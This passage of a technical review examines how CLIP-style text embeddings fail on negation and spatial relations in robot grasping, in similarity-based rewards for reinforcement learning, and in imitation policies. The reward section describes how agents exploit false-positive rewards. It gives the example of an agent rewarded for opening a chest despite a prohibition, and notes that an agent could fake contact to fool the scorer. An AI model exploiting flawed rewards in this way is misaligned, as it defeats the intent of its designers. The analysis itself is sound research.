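CROG showed its advantage in new scenes with objects it had seen in training. On a real robot with unfamiliar objects, it identified the target in only 60% to 65% of attempts. F3RM, which used CLIP without further training, did best on new categories.

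### What cropping removes

A crop of the corn flakes does not show the bowl. OCID-VLG uses relations only when the scene contains another object of the same kind, so CLIP may have to choose between two nearly identical crops. Even with a perfect text encoder, its choice would then be no better than chance. *Language-guided Robot Grasping* attributes the poor results on relations to the spatial information lost in cropping.

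The text may also cause errors, because the bowl's crop matches a word in the instruction. Counting how often CLIP chose the bowl and how often it chose the wrong box would help separate the two causes, but the published scores combine these errors.

Other comparisons suggest that cropping is not the only problem. GLIP, a pretrained detector, received the whole photograph and instruction, but its overlap with the target was only 30.3%, compared with 25.7% when CLIP ranked SAM's crops. GLIP is a different model, so this is indirect evidence about CLIP. In *Open3DSG* (2024), CLIP and NegCLIP received images showing both objects of a pair, but they did worse at identifying the relation between the objects than a method that used a language model. In *Towards Open-World Grasping with Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), methods that add visual marks to the image for CLIP found objects reasonably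 well in OCID-VLG scenes but failed to relate them to each other.

CROG normally uses one vector for the whole sentence and a separate vector for each token. In a control experiment without the component that processes the token vectors, its overlap fell only from 81.1% to 78.2%. A single sentence vector can therefore carry most of what these instructions require, provided that the model receives the whole scene as input and learns how to use the vector. The result does not show that CLIP's original vector contains the same information, because CROG also retrains the text encoder. Much of the performance comes from CROG's own training, since a version without CLIP's weights still reached 73.9%.

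Cropping can make the target object easier to locate, which helps explain why robots use it. Tziafas, Li and colleagues (2024), in *3D Feature Distillation with Object-Centric Priors*, compared vectors from object crops with vectors from image patches. In simulated scenes with known object outlines, the overlap with the target was 83.1% for crops and 57.0% for patches. The robot they built on this method identified the right object in 84% of 50 simulated trials and 80% of 10 real ones. Its instructions described objects by name, attribute or use, so it mattered little that the crops left out neighbouring objects. Requests such as "I want something sweet" failed most often. Tziafas and colleagues suggest bag-of-words behaviour as a possible cause, but such a request also requires the system to infer which object is sweet.

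### Queries with "not" and "other than"

The grasping tests of F3RM and LERF-TOGO have no category for negated queries, and OCID-VLG's templates contain no negation.

Gu, Kuwajerwala and colleagues (2023), in *ConceptGraphs*, did test negation, although the task was to find an object in a robot's map and did not involve grasping it. The map holds a CLIP vector and a written caption for each object. One method picks the object whose vector is most similar to the query. The other gives the captions and positions to the language model GPT-4 and lets it choose. In a laboratory with clothes, tools and toys, the two methods found the right object this often:

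| Query type | Example | CLIP similarity | GPT-4 with captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | "A yellow jacket" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Use | "Something to use for cooling a CPU" | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Negation | "Something to drink other than soda" | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Many of the negated queries also describe an object by its use, which CLIP handles poorly even without negation, and the test has no minimal pairs to isolate negation's effect. But CLIP also failed on "Shoes that are not red and white", which doesn't require inferring an object from its use.

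Cropping is unlikely to be the cause here, because a picture of the shoes alone is enough to check their colour. The other possible causes are the text vector and the comparison by cosine similarity. The comparison is the more likely of the two, given the evidence that CLIP's text encoder registers negation. GPT-4's success does not show which is responsible, because GPT-4 replaces both.

On Replica, a set of scanned rooms and offices, CLIP's first choice was right for 26% of negated queries and GPT-4's for 80%. *OpenSplatGraph* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test with a newer map and got 51% for CLIP and 80% for GPT-4. CLIP's score almost doubled without any special treatment of negation. Some queries are easy to satisfy by accident, since an office contains many correct answers to "Something small, unlike a couch", so better object vectors could raise the score even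 if the system still ignored "unlike".

### What systems from 2025 and 2026 use

Recent systems often use CLIP to find objects but leave relations and negation to other components. Nguyen and colleagues' OpenSplatGraph locates objects by CLIP similarity, then compares their positions and bounding boxes to work out relations such as "on", "under" and "inside". It records these in a scene graph, which lists objects and the relations between them. In their tests, the graph raised the share of correct first choices from 36% to 50%. They also demonstrated the system on a mobile robot that navigates to objects and picks them up, but report no success rate for the robot.

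*DynamicGSG* (2025) divides the work similarly. Matching against the graph helped most with relations, while GPT-4o did better than CLIP similarity on negation and on queries about an object's use. In *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026), the language model Qwen3-Coder picks the requested object from a scene graph.

Using language models introduces other problems. *Free-form language-based robotic reasoning and grasping* (2025) describes a system that uses a vision-language model to choose what to grasp from a photograph and an instruction. The model's answers often included nonexistent spatial relations, and they varied for the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to make them repeatable.

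Other researchers still train grasping models directly. *Attribute-based Object Grounding and Robot Grasp Detection with Spatial Reasoning* (2025) reports a grasp score 13.61% above CROG's on OCID-VLG, and *MapleGrasp* (2025) and *GeoLanG* (2026) also use this benchmark. OCID-VLG contains no negated instructions, so higher scores on it don't show that these models can follow "not the mug".

Adding a language model does not remove the dependence on CLIP either. OpenSplatGraph adds objects to its graph only when a query prompts it to look for them. If earlier queries mentioned soda but not juice, the graph may contain no juice for the language model to choose when someone asks for a drink other than soda.

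## Reinforcement learning rewarded by similarity to an instruction

A grasping robot uses the similarity between text and image once, to choose an object. In reinforcement learning, the similarity can serve as the agent's reward over a million training steps. Errors then matter more, because the agent keeps trying new behaviour and repeats whatever scores well, including behaviour that the instruction forbids. Huang and colleagues studied how often such rewards are wrong and how the errors affect learning.

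### From a similarity score to a reward

In many games and robot tasks, the agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Until it reaches the goal by chance, it has nothing to learn from. Huang and colleagues model this search as a random walk, whose expected duration grows with the square of the distance to the goal. If ten instructions split that distance into ten equal parts, and the agent earns a reward for completing each part, the search takes a tenth of the time.

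To provide these extra rewards, a program adds the cosine similarity between the agent's recent trajectory $\tau_t$ and the current instruction $l$ to the environment's own reward $r^e_t$:

$$r_t=r^e_t+w\,\cos\big(E(\tau_t),E(l)\big)$$

Here $E$ is the encoder and $w$ sets the weight of the similarity. The program adds up the similarity rewards for each instruction and moves to the next instruction when the sum reaches 2.0. Nothing checks whether the agent has carried out the instruction.

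The experiments used two existing reward models of this kind. Pixl2R compares the instruction with the latest video frame only, while ELLM- compares it with the changes over several recent frames. The encoders were CLIP and X-CLIP, a relative of CLIP trained on videos and text. There were three environments:

- Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game that resembles Minecraft
- Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, with 97 handwritten instructions such as "climb down the middle ladder"
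- a task in Minigrid, a simple grid world, where the agent must visit objects in several rooms in the right order

These games look very different from web photographs, so Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders on recordings of expert play paired with instructions. They had about 80,000 pairs for Crafter and Minigrid but only about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. X-CLIP did badly even after fine-tuning; in Crafter, only 21% of the pairs it accepted were correct, compared with a reported 98% for CLIP. They therefore used CLIP to train the agents.

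### Scores for negated, reversed and reordered pairs

Before training any agents, Huang and colleagues took correct pairs of trajectory and instruction and changed one side. The examples below are illustrative:

| Change | What the agent does | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Climbs the ladder | "Do not climb the ladder" |
| Reversal | The same frames in reverse order | "Climb the ladder" |
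| Order swap | Climbs the ladder, then takes the key | "Take the key, climb the ladder" |
| Shortened trajectory | Climbs the ladder | "Climb the ladder, take the key" |
| Shortened instruction | Climbs the ladder, then takes the key | "Climb the ladder" |

They compared the scores of these pairs with those of correct pairs and of mismatched pairs, in which the instruction belongs to a different trajectory. In all three environments, the reward models gave high scores to the altered pairs, which should have scored low.

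The negation test is the most informative about language because it changes only the instruction and keeps the trajectory the same. It extends the finding of affirmation bias from photographs to an agent's behaviour. It does not show whether the text vector omits the "not" or represents it too weakly to affect the cosine similarity. The earlier evidence from CLIP's text encoder favours the second explanation, although fine-tuning on game recordings may have changed the encoder.

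An earlier version of the paper describes fine-tuning with similar altered pairs as hard negatives, which the current version no longer mentions. If those pairs included negated instructions, the error persisted even after training directly against it.

Results for reversal and order swaps depend at least as much on how the reward model processes images as on the text encoder. CLIP embeds single images, so another network has to combine the frames of a trajectory, and a reward model that uses only the latest frame has no information about order. A high score for a reversed trajectory is therefore little evidence about the text encoder. The last row of the table is a doubtful test, because an agent that climbs the ladder and then takes the key has still followed the instruction "climb the ladder".

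Huang and colleagues also argue that cosine similarity may confuse "take the red pill" with "take the blue pill" because the sentences share most of their words. The five changes do not test that claim because none of them replaces one object or colour with another. CLIP is usually good at telling colours apart when there is only one object.

### A reward for opening the chest

Suppose an agent is given the instruction "do not open the chest". If it opens the chest, its trajectory might have a similarity of 0.80 with "open the chest" and 0.75 with the negated instruction (all scores here are invented). If it walks past the chest, its trajectory might have a similarity of 0.30 with the negated instruction, because the trajectory shows little that the words describe.

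If $w$ is 1, the agent earns 0.75 per step while opening the chest and 0.30 per step while walking past it. Three steps of opening the chest bring the total to 2.25, which is above the cap, so the program marks the instruction as complete and moves on. The agent needs seven steps to reach the cap by walking past. Reinforcement learning normally discounts later rewards, so the agent learns to open the chest.

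In this example, adding "not" to the instruction lowers the score by 0.05, which is far too little to make obedience the better choice. The reward would work only if negating the instruction reversed the ranking of the two trajectories.

The pointer that moves from one instruction to the next causes a separate problem. It works only if each instruction is completed by some event, and no event completes "do not open the chest". Even a perfect encoder could reward the agent for leaving the chest alone during the first few steps. Once the pointer moved on, the agent could open the chest without penalty, so a prohibition needs a penalty that stays in force.

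### Why false rewards can do more damage than missing ones

A false positive rewards behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction, and a false negative fails to reward behaviour that does. At worst, false negatives leave the agent to learn as if it had no instructions, whereas false positives reinforce the wrong behaviour.

Huang and colleagues treat the similarity reward as an estimate $h(s)$ of the reward the agent can still expect from state $s$. If the goal is 20 steps away and each step multiplies future reward by 0.95, the true value is $0.95^{20}$, or 0.36. A false positive that makes the goal appear five steps away raises the estimate to 0.77. The agent then moves towards a state that is worse than it seems, and later has to go back and carry out the instruction properly.

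They build on an existing result about learning with such estimates. It splits the gap between the agent's policy and the best one into two parts, one due to imperfect learning and the other, the bias, due to the estimate. The bias is at most

$$(1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\sum_{t\ge1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big[h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big]\right)$$

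$\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\beta$ controls how heavily the agent relies on the estimate. $V^*$ is the true value under the best policy $\pi^*$, and $\tilde V^*$ is the best value in the task with the added rewards. The first sum grows when the estimate is too low along the best policy's path, and the second grows when the estimate is too high along the path of the agent's policy $\pi$. If the estimate is suitably pessimistic, the second sum is never positive, so false negatives affect only the first. False positives can make the second sum positive and draw the agent towards more states with inflated estimates.

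The paper overstates the resulting bias by describing it as having no upper bound. If the estimates lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, as in Crafter and Minigrid, the second sum cannot exceed 20, though that limit is too loose to be useful. An upper bound also cannot establish which kind of error does more harm in practice, so the claim about relative harm depends on experiments.

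For these, Huang and colleagues replaced CLIP with a program that read the agent's position directly from Montezuma's Revenge. They could then add chosen errors to otherwise perfect rewards. All the agents used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and most also received a curiosity reward from a method called RND, which rewards unfamiliar observations. Each agent had to get through three rooms:

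| Rewards added to the game's own | Learning speed (higher is faster) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | All failed | 0% |
| Perfect instruction rewards | 0.287 | 100% |
| Curiosity | 0.550 | 100% |
| Curiosity and perfect instruction rewards | 0.608 | 100% |
| Curiosity and instruction rewards that also pay for coming close | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Curiosity and instruction rewards that ignore order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

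The agent with curiosity alone is the extreme case of false negatives because it receives no instruction rewards. Its learning speed is 0.058 lower than with perfect instruction rewards. Small rewards for coming near a target lower the speed by 0.425, and ignoring the order of the instructions lowers it by 0.557. The results for coming near a target varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.187, but the differences are large.

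The last row shows how insensitivity to order can harm a policy. The agent kept trying to follow the final instruction, "walk left to the door", without first getting the key. Completing every instruction would still have earned the largest total reward, but the agent rarely discovered this.

An agent also learned faster with curiosity alone than with perfect instruction rewards alone. The curious agent found a shortcut, jumping straight to a rope instead of taking the ladder and conveyor belt in the instructions. Following instructions correctly can therefore slow an agent down when they describe an inefficient route.

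A second experiment varied the amount of error. One version removed a percentage of the correct rewards, and the other added a single reward of 0.1, a tenth of a correct reward, to the same percentage of irrelevant states. The false positives again did more harm, but the comparison is uneven. If a game had 10 correct rewards and 1,000 irrelevant states, an error rate of 10 per cent would remove one reward of 1 in the first version and add 100 rewards of 0.1, a total of 10, in the second. The three-room results are better evidence, although they too depend on the size and placement of the false rewards.

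### Agents with similarity rewards did worse than curious ones

Huang and colleagues next trained agents with the actual CLIP rewards and compared them with agents that used DEIR, another curiosity method. The scores combine the success rates for the individual instructions and are comparable only within a column:

| Rewards added to the environment's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter | Average difference from curiosity |
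|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | – |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 | −49% |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |
| Curiosity and Pixl2R | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 | −38% |
| Curiosity and ELLM- | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 | −27% |

Agents trained with the similarity rewards scored lower than agents with no added reward in all three environments, although the difference in Montezuma's Revenge was small. Adding the similarity rewards to a curiosity reward reduced the score sharply in Minigrid and Crafter. *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023), by three of the same four researchers, had reported a similar problem a year earlier. It attributed earlier successes with language rewards to weak comparison agents. In its experiments, agents rewarded for partly matching trajectories learned more slowly than agents without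 language rewards.

Maps of where the agents collected rewards suggest that false positives were one cause. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards across large parts of the room, even for falling off cliffs. Minigrid also had many false negatives, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its abstract graphics. Missing rewards alone should leave an agent close to the 24.9 it scores without instructions, so the lower scores of 12.4 and 19.4 suggest that false positives also did harm there.

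Crafter is weaker evidence because the experiment gave the agent a fixed list of instructions for finding a diamond, while the game's usual aim is to survive and explore. An earlier version of the paper acknowledges that the list held the agent back because it did not cover events such as a zombie attack. Some of the loss in Crafter may therefore come from following this list.

The reward models had seemed much more reliable on recorded play. For ELLM- in Crafter, the paper lists a precision of 0.985, meaning fewer than 2% of the accepted pairs were wrong. Huang and colleagues blame the later failures on situations unlike the training data, which is plausible because expert recordings contain few falls from cliffs and a learning agent produces many. But the listed precision may be too high. With the listed recall of 0.970, it implies an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of about 0.98,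 while the paper gives 0.85. If the recall and F1 score are correct, the precision is only about 0.76, and the reward model was already making many errors on familiar data.

None of these agents was trained on a negated instruction. The negation test scored recorded pairs, and the training runs measured how errors in general affect ordinary instructions. Together, the results make it likely that "do not open the chest" would mislead an agent, but they do not show how often.

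### BiMI: fewer and smaller rewards

Huang and colleagues propose a remedy called BiMI (binary mutual information). Its first part replaces the stream of similarity rewards with a single reward of 1, which the agent receives when the similarity passes a threshold $\hat q$. The program then moves on to the next instruction. They set the threshold so that at least 90% of a separate collection of correct pairs pass it.

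The second part reduces rewards that occur suspiciously often. Mutual information measures how much the trajectory reveals about which instruction the agent is following. If the reward for "climb the ladder" appears whatever the agent does, it reveals very little. A simplified version of this idea gives the formula

$$r_{\text{BiMI}}=\max\big(\mathbf 1[\text{similarity}\ge\hat q]-p(l),\,0\big)$$

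The indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 when the similarity reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The program estimates $p(l)$ as instruction $l$'s share of all the times the threshold was reached in the previous round of training. Reaching the threshold gives a reward of 0.9 for an instruction with a share of 0.1, and 0.5 for one with a share of 0.5.

| Rewards added to the environment's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
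|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.42 |
| Curiosity and Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| Curiosity and ELLM- with BiMI | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

The paper reports average improvements of 67% for Pixl2R and 22% for ELLM- over the same reward models without BiMI. Most of the improvement comes from Minigrid, where Pixl2R's score rose from 12.4 to 37.5. The threshold alone accounts for about three quarters of that rise. In Crafter, the threshold helped, but the mutual-information term more than cancelled the gain because it penalised actions that the agent must repeat to survive, such as drinking water.

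Curiosity alone is the more demanding comparison. Adding BiMI to curiosity raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge by 53% with Pixl2R and 60% with ELLM-. Huang and colleagues explain this substantial gain well: the rare instruction rewards mark important points, and curiosity helps the agent explore between them. In Minigrid, the combination was only slightly better than curiosity alone, and in Crafter it was 34% to 44% worse.

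BiMI does not solve the chest problem. If the threshold is 0.70, opening the chest under "do not open the chest" still passes, with a similarity of 0.75. With a share of 0.1, the agent receives 0.9 for opening the chest and nothing for walking past it. The original rewards were 0.75 and 0.30 per step, so the threshold removes even the small reward for obeying. The program also moves on to the next instruction as if the agent had complied.

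A higher threshold would help only if negation lowered the score by more than the scores of correct pairs normally vary. The mutual-information term cannot correct the error either, because it can shrink a reward but never turn it into a penalty. A more direct solution would be to identify the forbidden action in the text, here "open the chest", compute the similarity with that phrase and subtract it from the reward. Know-Thy-Not and similar methods handle excluded objects in images this way. Subtracting the similarity would also provide the lasting penalty that a prohibition needs, but false positives would penalise harmless behaviour.

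### Rewards from generative models

These results all concern encoders that reduce a trajectory and an instruction to vectors. A generative vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, can instead answer a question such as "Has the agent opened the chest?" A program can then convert the answer into a penalty without comparing "open" with "do not open". This may help with negation, since GPT-4 did far better than CLIP similarity on the negated queries in ConceptGraphs. But that test only required a single choice from a list of captions, whereas an agent could spend a million steps learning to exploit a reward.

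An agent rewarded by similarity to an instruction can exploit the model's visual errors. With only one camera, for example, a robot arm can line up its gripper with the target and appear to touch it while still far away. A fair test of negation would therefore train agents on minimal pairs such as "open the chest" and "do not open the chest", then check whether the chest is actually open instead of relying on the similarity score.

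## Imitation policies conditioned on a frozen sentence embedding

A policy that receives a frozen sentence vector can often learn to copy a demonstrator's actions without using the meaning of the sentence. If there are only ten instructions, any ten distinct vectors are enough to show which behaviour to copy.

Robotics researchers have tested how much the sentence matters by swapping the text encoder and retraining the policy. Differences in how much the instructions varied explain why their results seem inconsistent.

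### Replacing the instruction with "Task 5"

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a simulated benchmark of 130 household tasks for a robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations per task. It tests lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. The paper's language experiment used ten long tasks and a transformer policy that received the frozen sentence vector as an extra token alongside the visual tokens.

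They trained this policy with vectors from BERT, CLIP and GPT-2, an early generative language model. As a control, they replaced each instruction with a string such as "Task 5" and encoded that string with BERT.

| Source of the text vector | Success while learning each task (higher is better) | Forgetting of earlier tasks (lower is better) | Overall score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
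| CLIP | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| "Task 5" and similar strings | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. With three runs per encoder, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the strings, which described nothing about the task, did about as well as real instructions.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the sentence embeddings work as a bag of words that distinguishes the tasks. The experiment supports the claim that the embeddings distinguish the tasks, but it can't test whether they work as a bag of words. An encoder that represented word order perfectly would also produce ten distinct vectors, and the policy wouldn't need the information about word order.

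"Task 5" and "Task 6" differ by one character, so BERT probably gives them similar vectors. The policy still learned to treat them differently, which suggests that a policy can separate two instructions it has trained on even when their vectors are very similar.

The same caution applies to relational instructions. In another part of the benchmark, LIBERO-Spatial, each scene contains two identical bowls, and the instruction identifies one by its location or its relation to another object. A policy trained on all ten tasks together, using BERT's vectors, scored 0.83 overall. But each task has one fixed instruction, so the policy could have learned to treat the ten vectors as task labels without learning what "next to" means.

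### Contrastive sentence encoders on CALVIN

Mees and colleagues found that the choice of encoder did matter on CALVIN, another simulated benchmark. Their policy, HULC, learned from six hours of recordings in which people steered a robot arm freely around a tabletop. Other people described about 1% of the recordings in their own words, so the same task can have several wordings. The test covers 34 kinds of task in 1,000 chains of five instructions, and the score is the average number of instructions the policy completes per chain before its first failure.

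| Text encoder | Contrastive training | Average instructions completed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | Sentence pairs | 2.64 |
| DistilRoBERTa | Sentence pairs | 2.50 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 2.42 |
| MPNet | Sentence pairs | 2.24 |
| DistilRoBERTa | None | 2.21 |
| BERT | None | 2.03 |
| MPNet | None | 1.92 |

The clearest evidence comes from DistilRoBERTa and MPNet, which Mees and colleagues tested with and without contrastive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the score by 0.29 for DistilRoBERTa and 0.32 for MPNet, well beyond the variation between runs. The CLIP result is harder to interpret because they also replaced the image encoder with CLIP's. They suggest that the simulated images differ too much from the photographs CLIP was trained on.

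Closer vectors for sentences with similar meanings could help a policy apply what it learned from one wording to another, but the results only partly fit this explanation. MPNet's success rate on the first instruction in a chain rose from 71.5% to 77.4%, as expected. DistilRoBERTa's rate hardly changed (77.8% to 78.1%), and its advantage appeared only later in the chain.

The policy's own training mattered just as much. Many CALVIN instructions about blocks differ only in a colour word, and Mees and colleagues argue that a policy must learn from the demonstrations which block that word refers to. They added a contrastive loss that matches each stretch of video with its instruction. Without it, the score fell from 2.64 to 2.29, a slightly larger drop than the one from using a language model without contrastive fine-tuning.

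### Task aliasing on MetaWorld

*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared text vectors with one-hot codes, which are lists of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the instruction. All such codes are equally far apart, so they carry no information about which tasks are alike. The LIV model is a pair of encoders initialized with CLIP's weights and trained further on videos of people working in kitchens.

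For each image encoder, they trained one policy with text vectors and one with one-hot codes. VIP and R3M have no text encoder of their own and used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Image encoder | FrankaKitchen, text | FrankaKitchen, one-hot | MetaWorld, text | MetaWorld, one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 22.0 | 14.8 | 19.4 | 28.6 |
| VIP | 18.0 | 15.6 | 24.2 | 28.3 |
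| R3M | 18.7 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 18.1 |
| LIV | 29.3 | 17.6 | 30.6 | 26.1 |

CLIP's text vectors did worse than one-hot codes on MetaWorld but better on FrankaKitchen. The MetaWorld data consist of 50,000 short episodes of random movement, and a program labelled each one with everything the robot achieved. The labels included 2,311 different descriptions, such as "close drawer turn faucet right push black mug right". The test used only six short instructions, such as "close drawer".

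Ma and colleagues suspect that the text encoders failed to distinguish these descriptions, so the policy mixed up the corresponding behaviours. They call this task aliasing. One-hot codes avoid it because each description has its own code.

The toy encoder from the first section, which adds up a sentence's words, is an extreme case. It gives "turn faucet left push black mug right" and "turn faucet right push black mug left" the same vector, although the movements are opposite. If every word has equal weight, it also gives "turn faucet right" a cosine similarity of 0.70 with the full description quoted above. What the policy learns about the drawer and the mug could then affect how it responds to an instruction about the faucet.

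Another explanation is that the overlap is genuine but the data are poor. An episode in which a robot moves at random and achieves three things is a bad demonstration of any of them. With one-hot codes, the policy learns "close drawer" only from episodes in which the robot did just that. Ma and colleagues offer aliasing as a hypothesis, and comparing the distances between the descriptions would help test it.

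FrankaKitchen is puzzling for a different reason. It has just five fixed instructions, such as "open microwave", so one-hot codes should be enough. The explanation may be that a five-number code has little influence beside an image vector of about a thousand numbers. LIBERO's "Task 5" strings are a fairer control than one-hot codes because they produce vectors of the same length as the real instructions do. In FrankaKitchen, random vectors as long as the text embeddings would have shown whether the text's meaning helped.

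### Fixed instructions and new wordings

Apart from this anomaly, the results are compatible because the benchmarks require different properties of the vectors. A policy that reproduces a few fixed tasks, as in LIBERO, only needs a different vector for each task. When the wording of instructions varies or overlaps, the distances between vectors also matter, because a neural network tends to produce similar actions for similar inputs. This helps if similar vectors stand for similar tasks and hurts if they don't.

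Some recent systems also use a fixed set of instructions. Success on the 40 tasks of *JEPA Dots*, for example, would not show that its policy can interpret an instruction outside that set.

Yu and Mooney (2022), in *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, tested new instructions directly. Their simulated robot had to put one of three objects into one of two containers. It trained on 198 instructions, and the 102 test instructions named objects, colours or shapes that had not appeared in training. One-hot codes led to success in 4.9% of attempts, frozen CLIP text in 14.4% and frozen MiniLM text in 17.1%. (They cite the original MiniLM language model, which later sentence encoders of that name build on.)

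A text vector is clearly better than a code the policy has never seen, but this is weak evidence that the policy used the meaning of the new words. A robot that grasped perfectly but chose the object and container at random would succeed one time in six, or 16.7%. Even a policy trained directly on the test tasks succeeded only 69.3% of the time, and at that level of skill, random choices would succeed about 12% of the time. Choosing the right container and a random object would raise this to 23%, and all the container words had appeared in training. The policy could therefore have reached MiniLM's 17.1% without identifying any new object.

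Matching instructions by shared vocabulary alone can also select the opposite task. In *Reference Wording Shapes Retrieval of Robot Task Instructions*, Yelamanchi (2026) matched new wordings to 62 known robot tasks using only the words or letters they had in common. The best method was right 61.3% of the time, but it matched "plug the charger into the mains" with the task of unplugging the charger. The study used no policy or sentence encoder, but an encoder whose distances mostly reflect shared words would be prone to the same mistake.

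CLIP's distances between instructions also differ from those that a policy develops when it learns language from scratch. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained a simulated agent on 108 instructions without a pretrained text encoder, then compared each instruction's 15 nearest neighbours in the agent's embedding with those in other models. CLIP shared 31% of the agent's neighbours, random vectors shared 13%, and three large language models shared 68% to 70%.

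The agreement with language models is only coarse. When Milano and Nolfi compared only the nearest neighbour, it matched in about 5% of cases, and in 1% for CLIP. The experiment did not test whether a policy learns better from vectors that resemble the agent's own.

### How sharply a policy must respond to "not"

Suppose a robot has a mug and a bowl in front of it, 30 cm apart. "Mug" should send the gripper to the mug, and "not mug" should send it to the bowl. In the toy encoder, the two instructions have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Scaled to length 1, their vectors $u$ and $v$ are this far apart:

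$$\lVert u-v\rVert=\sqrt{2-2\cos(u,v)}\approx 0.197$$

If $g(u)$ is the position to which the policy moves the gripper, its average slope between the two instructions must be

$$\frac{\lVert g(u)-g(v)\rVert}{\lVert u-v\rVert}=\frac{0.30\text{ m}}{0.197}\approx 1.5\text{ m per unit}$$

The policy must respond at least this steeply somewhere between the two vectors. The vectors for "mug" and "bowl" are at right angles and so 1.41 apart, which means a slope of 0.21 m per unit is enough to separate them. The negated instruction requires a slope about seven times as steep.

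Training a policy only on "mug" and "bowl" does not require it to learn a response to embedding changes steep enough to act on "not". If the gripper moves at most 0.21 m per unit of change in the embedding, adding "not" moves it by at most 4 cm, and the robot probably still picks up the mug.

Demonstrations of both "mug" and "not mug" can produce the steeper slope, but they don't ensure the correct response to "not bowl". If the bowl was always on the right, a policy that learned to move 30 cm to the right whenever "not" appeared would fit the demonstrations. The correct movement depends on which object the instruction excludes and where the alternatives are, so a policy has to learn from examples that vary both.

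The handicap is probably smaller in CLIP than in the toy encoder. For negation, the distance of 0.31 from *Similarity Is Not Logic* would require a slope of 0.97 m per unit. Vectors for different objects are also closer together in CLIP than in the toy encoder. At the average similarity of 0.65 that Zaazou and Thomas measured between prompts for different words, separating two objects requires a slope of about 0.36 m per unit. Negation then needs a slope less than three times as steep as separating objects does, although the two measurements come from CLIP models of different sizes.

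When "not" changes an embedding, the direction of the change matters as well as its size. In CLIP, this direction varies between objects, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. If a policy learned a linear response to "not" for one object and ignored all other directions, it would make only 62% of the required movement for another object. The gripper would travel 19 cm instead of 30 cm and stop between the mug and the bowl.

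A policy trained on demonstrations with "not" may generalize less well to other negation words, such as "no". *Similarity Is Not Logic* isolated the part of the text vector that negation adds and used it to rank images. An image without the object outranked one with it 65% of the time for "not a", 59% for "without a" and 53% for "no", where chance is 50%.

Networks can learn steep responses without much difficulty, and the calculation somewhat exaggerates how steep a real policy's response must be. A robot usually makes many small movements and looks again after each one, so a slight difference at the start can grow. The policies in LIBERO and HULC also predict a mixture of possible movements, and a small change in the input can change which movement is most likely. It is harder to get the steep response in the right place for instructions outside the training data.

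### Negation in sentence encoders

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* found that an encoder trained on sentence pairs separated negated captions cleanly, so this kind of encoder might be a better choice than CLIP. Distances between longer sentences give less support for that choice.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tests whether sentence encoders place a sentence closer to a near-paraphrase than to its own negation. Cao took pairs of sentences whose similarity people had rated and used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. The encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 placed the near-paraphrase closer 71% of the time, and eight newer encoders averaged 77%, where guessing gives 50%.

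For the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", the newer encoder BGE gave a paraphrase a similarity of 0.88 (a distance of 0.49) and the negated sentence a similarity of 0.96 (a distance of 0.28). A policy using such vectors would have to ignore the larger change, caused by paraphrasing, and act on the smaller one, caused by negation. Responding more strongly to every difference would make the policy unstable under rewording, so its output needs to change sharply in some directions of the embedding space and very little in others.

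Cao's remedy leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the embedding coordinates that best separate negations from paraphrases. Cao tested it on a harder task, in which the encoder must find the true paraphrase among three sentences that combine negation with antonyms, so chance accuracy is 33%. Weights learned from 200 examples raised accuracy from 32% to 45% for all-mpnet-base-v2 and from 59% to 74% for the newer encoders. The encoders therefore already represented some of the negation, but it had too little influence on similarity. A policy's first layer could learn similar weights from negated instructions.

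Cao did not test all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an encoder often used in robotics. It is unlikely to handle negation better than all-mpnet-base-v2, a larger encoder from the same family, because larger encoders usually did better in Cao's tests.

Fine-tuning can instead change the distances between embeddings. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) introduced NegMPNet, a version of all-mpnet-base-v2 trained to push negated sentences away from correct paraphrases. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tuned the same encoder contrastively on a different set of sentence triples. A greater distance between "mug" and "not mug" would mean that a policy's output could change less steeply between the two, but it would not specify what to pick up instead of the mug.

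## CLIPort and instructions with spatial relations

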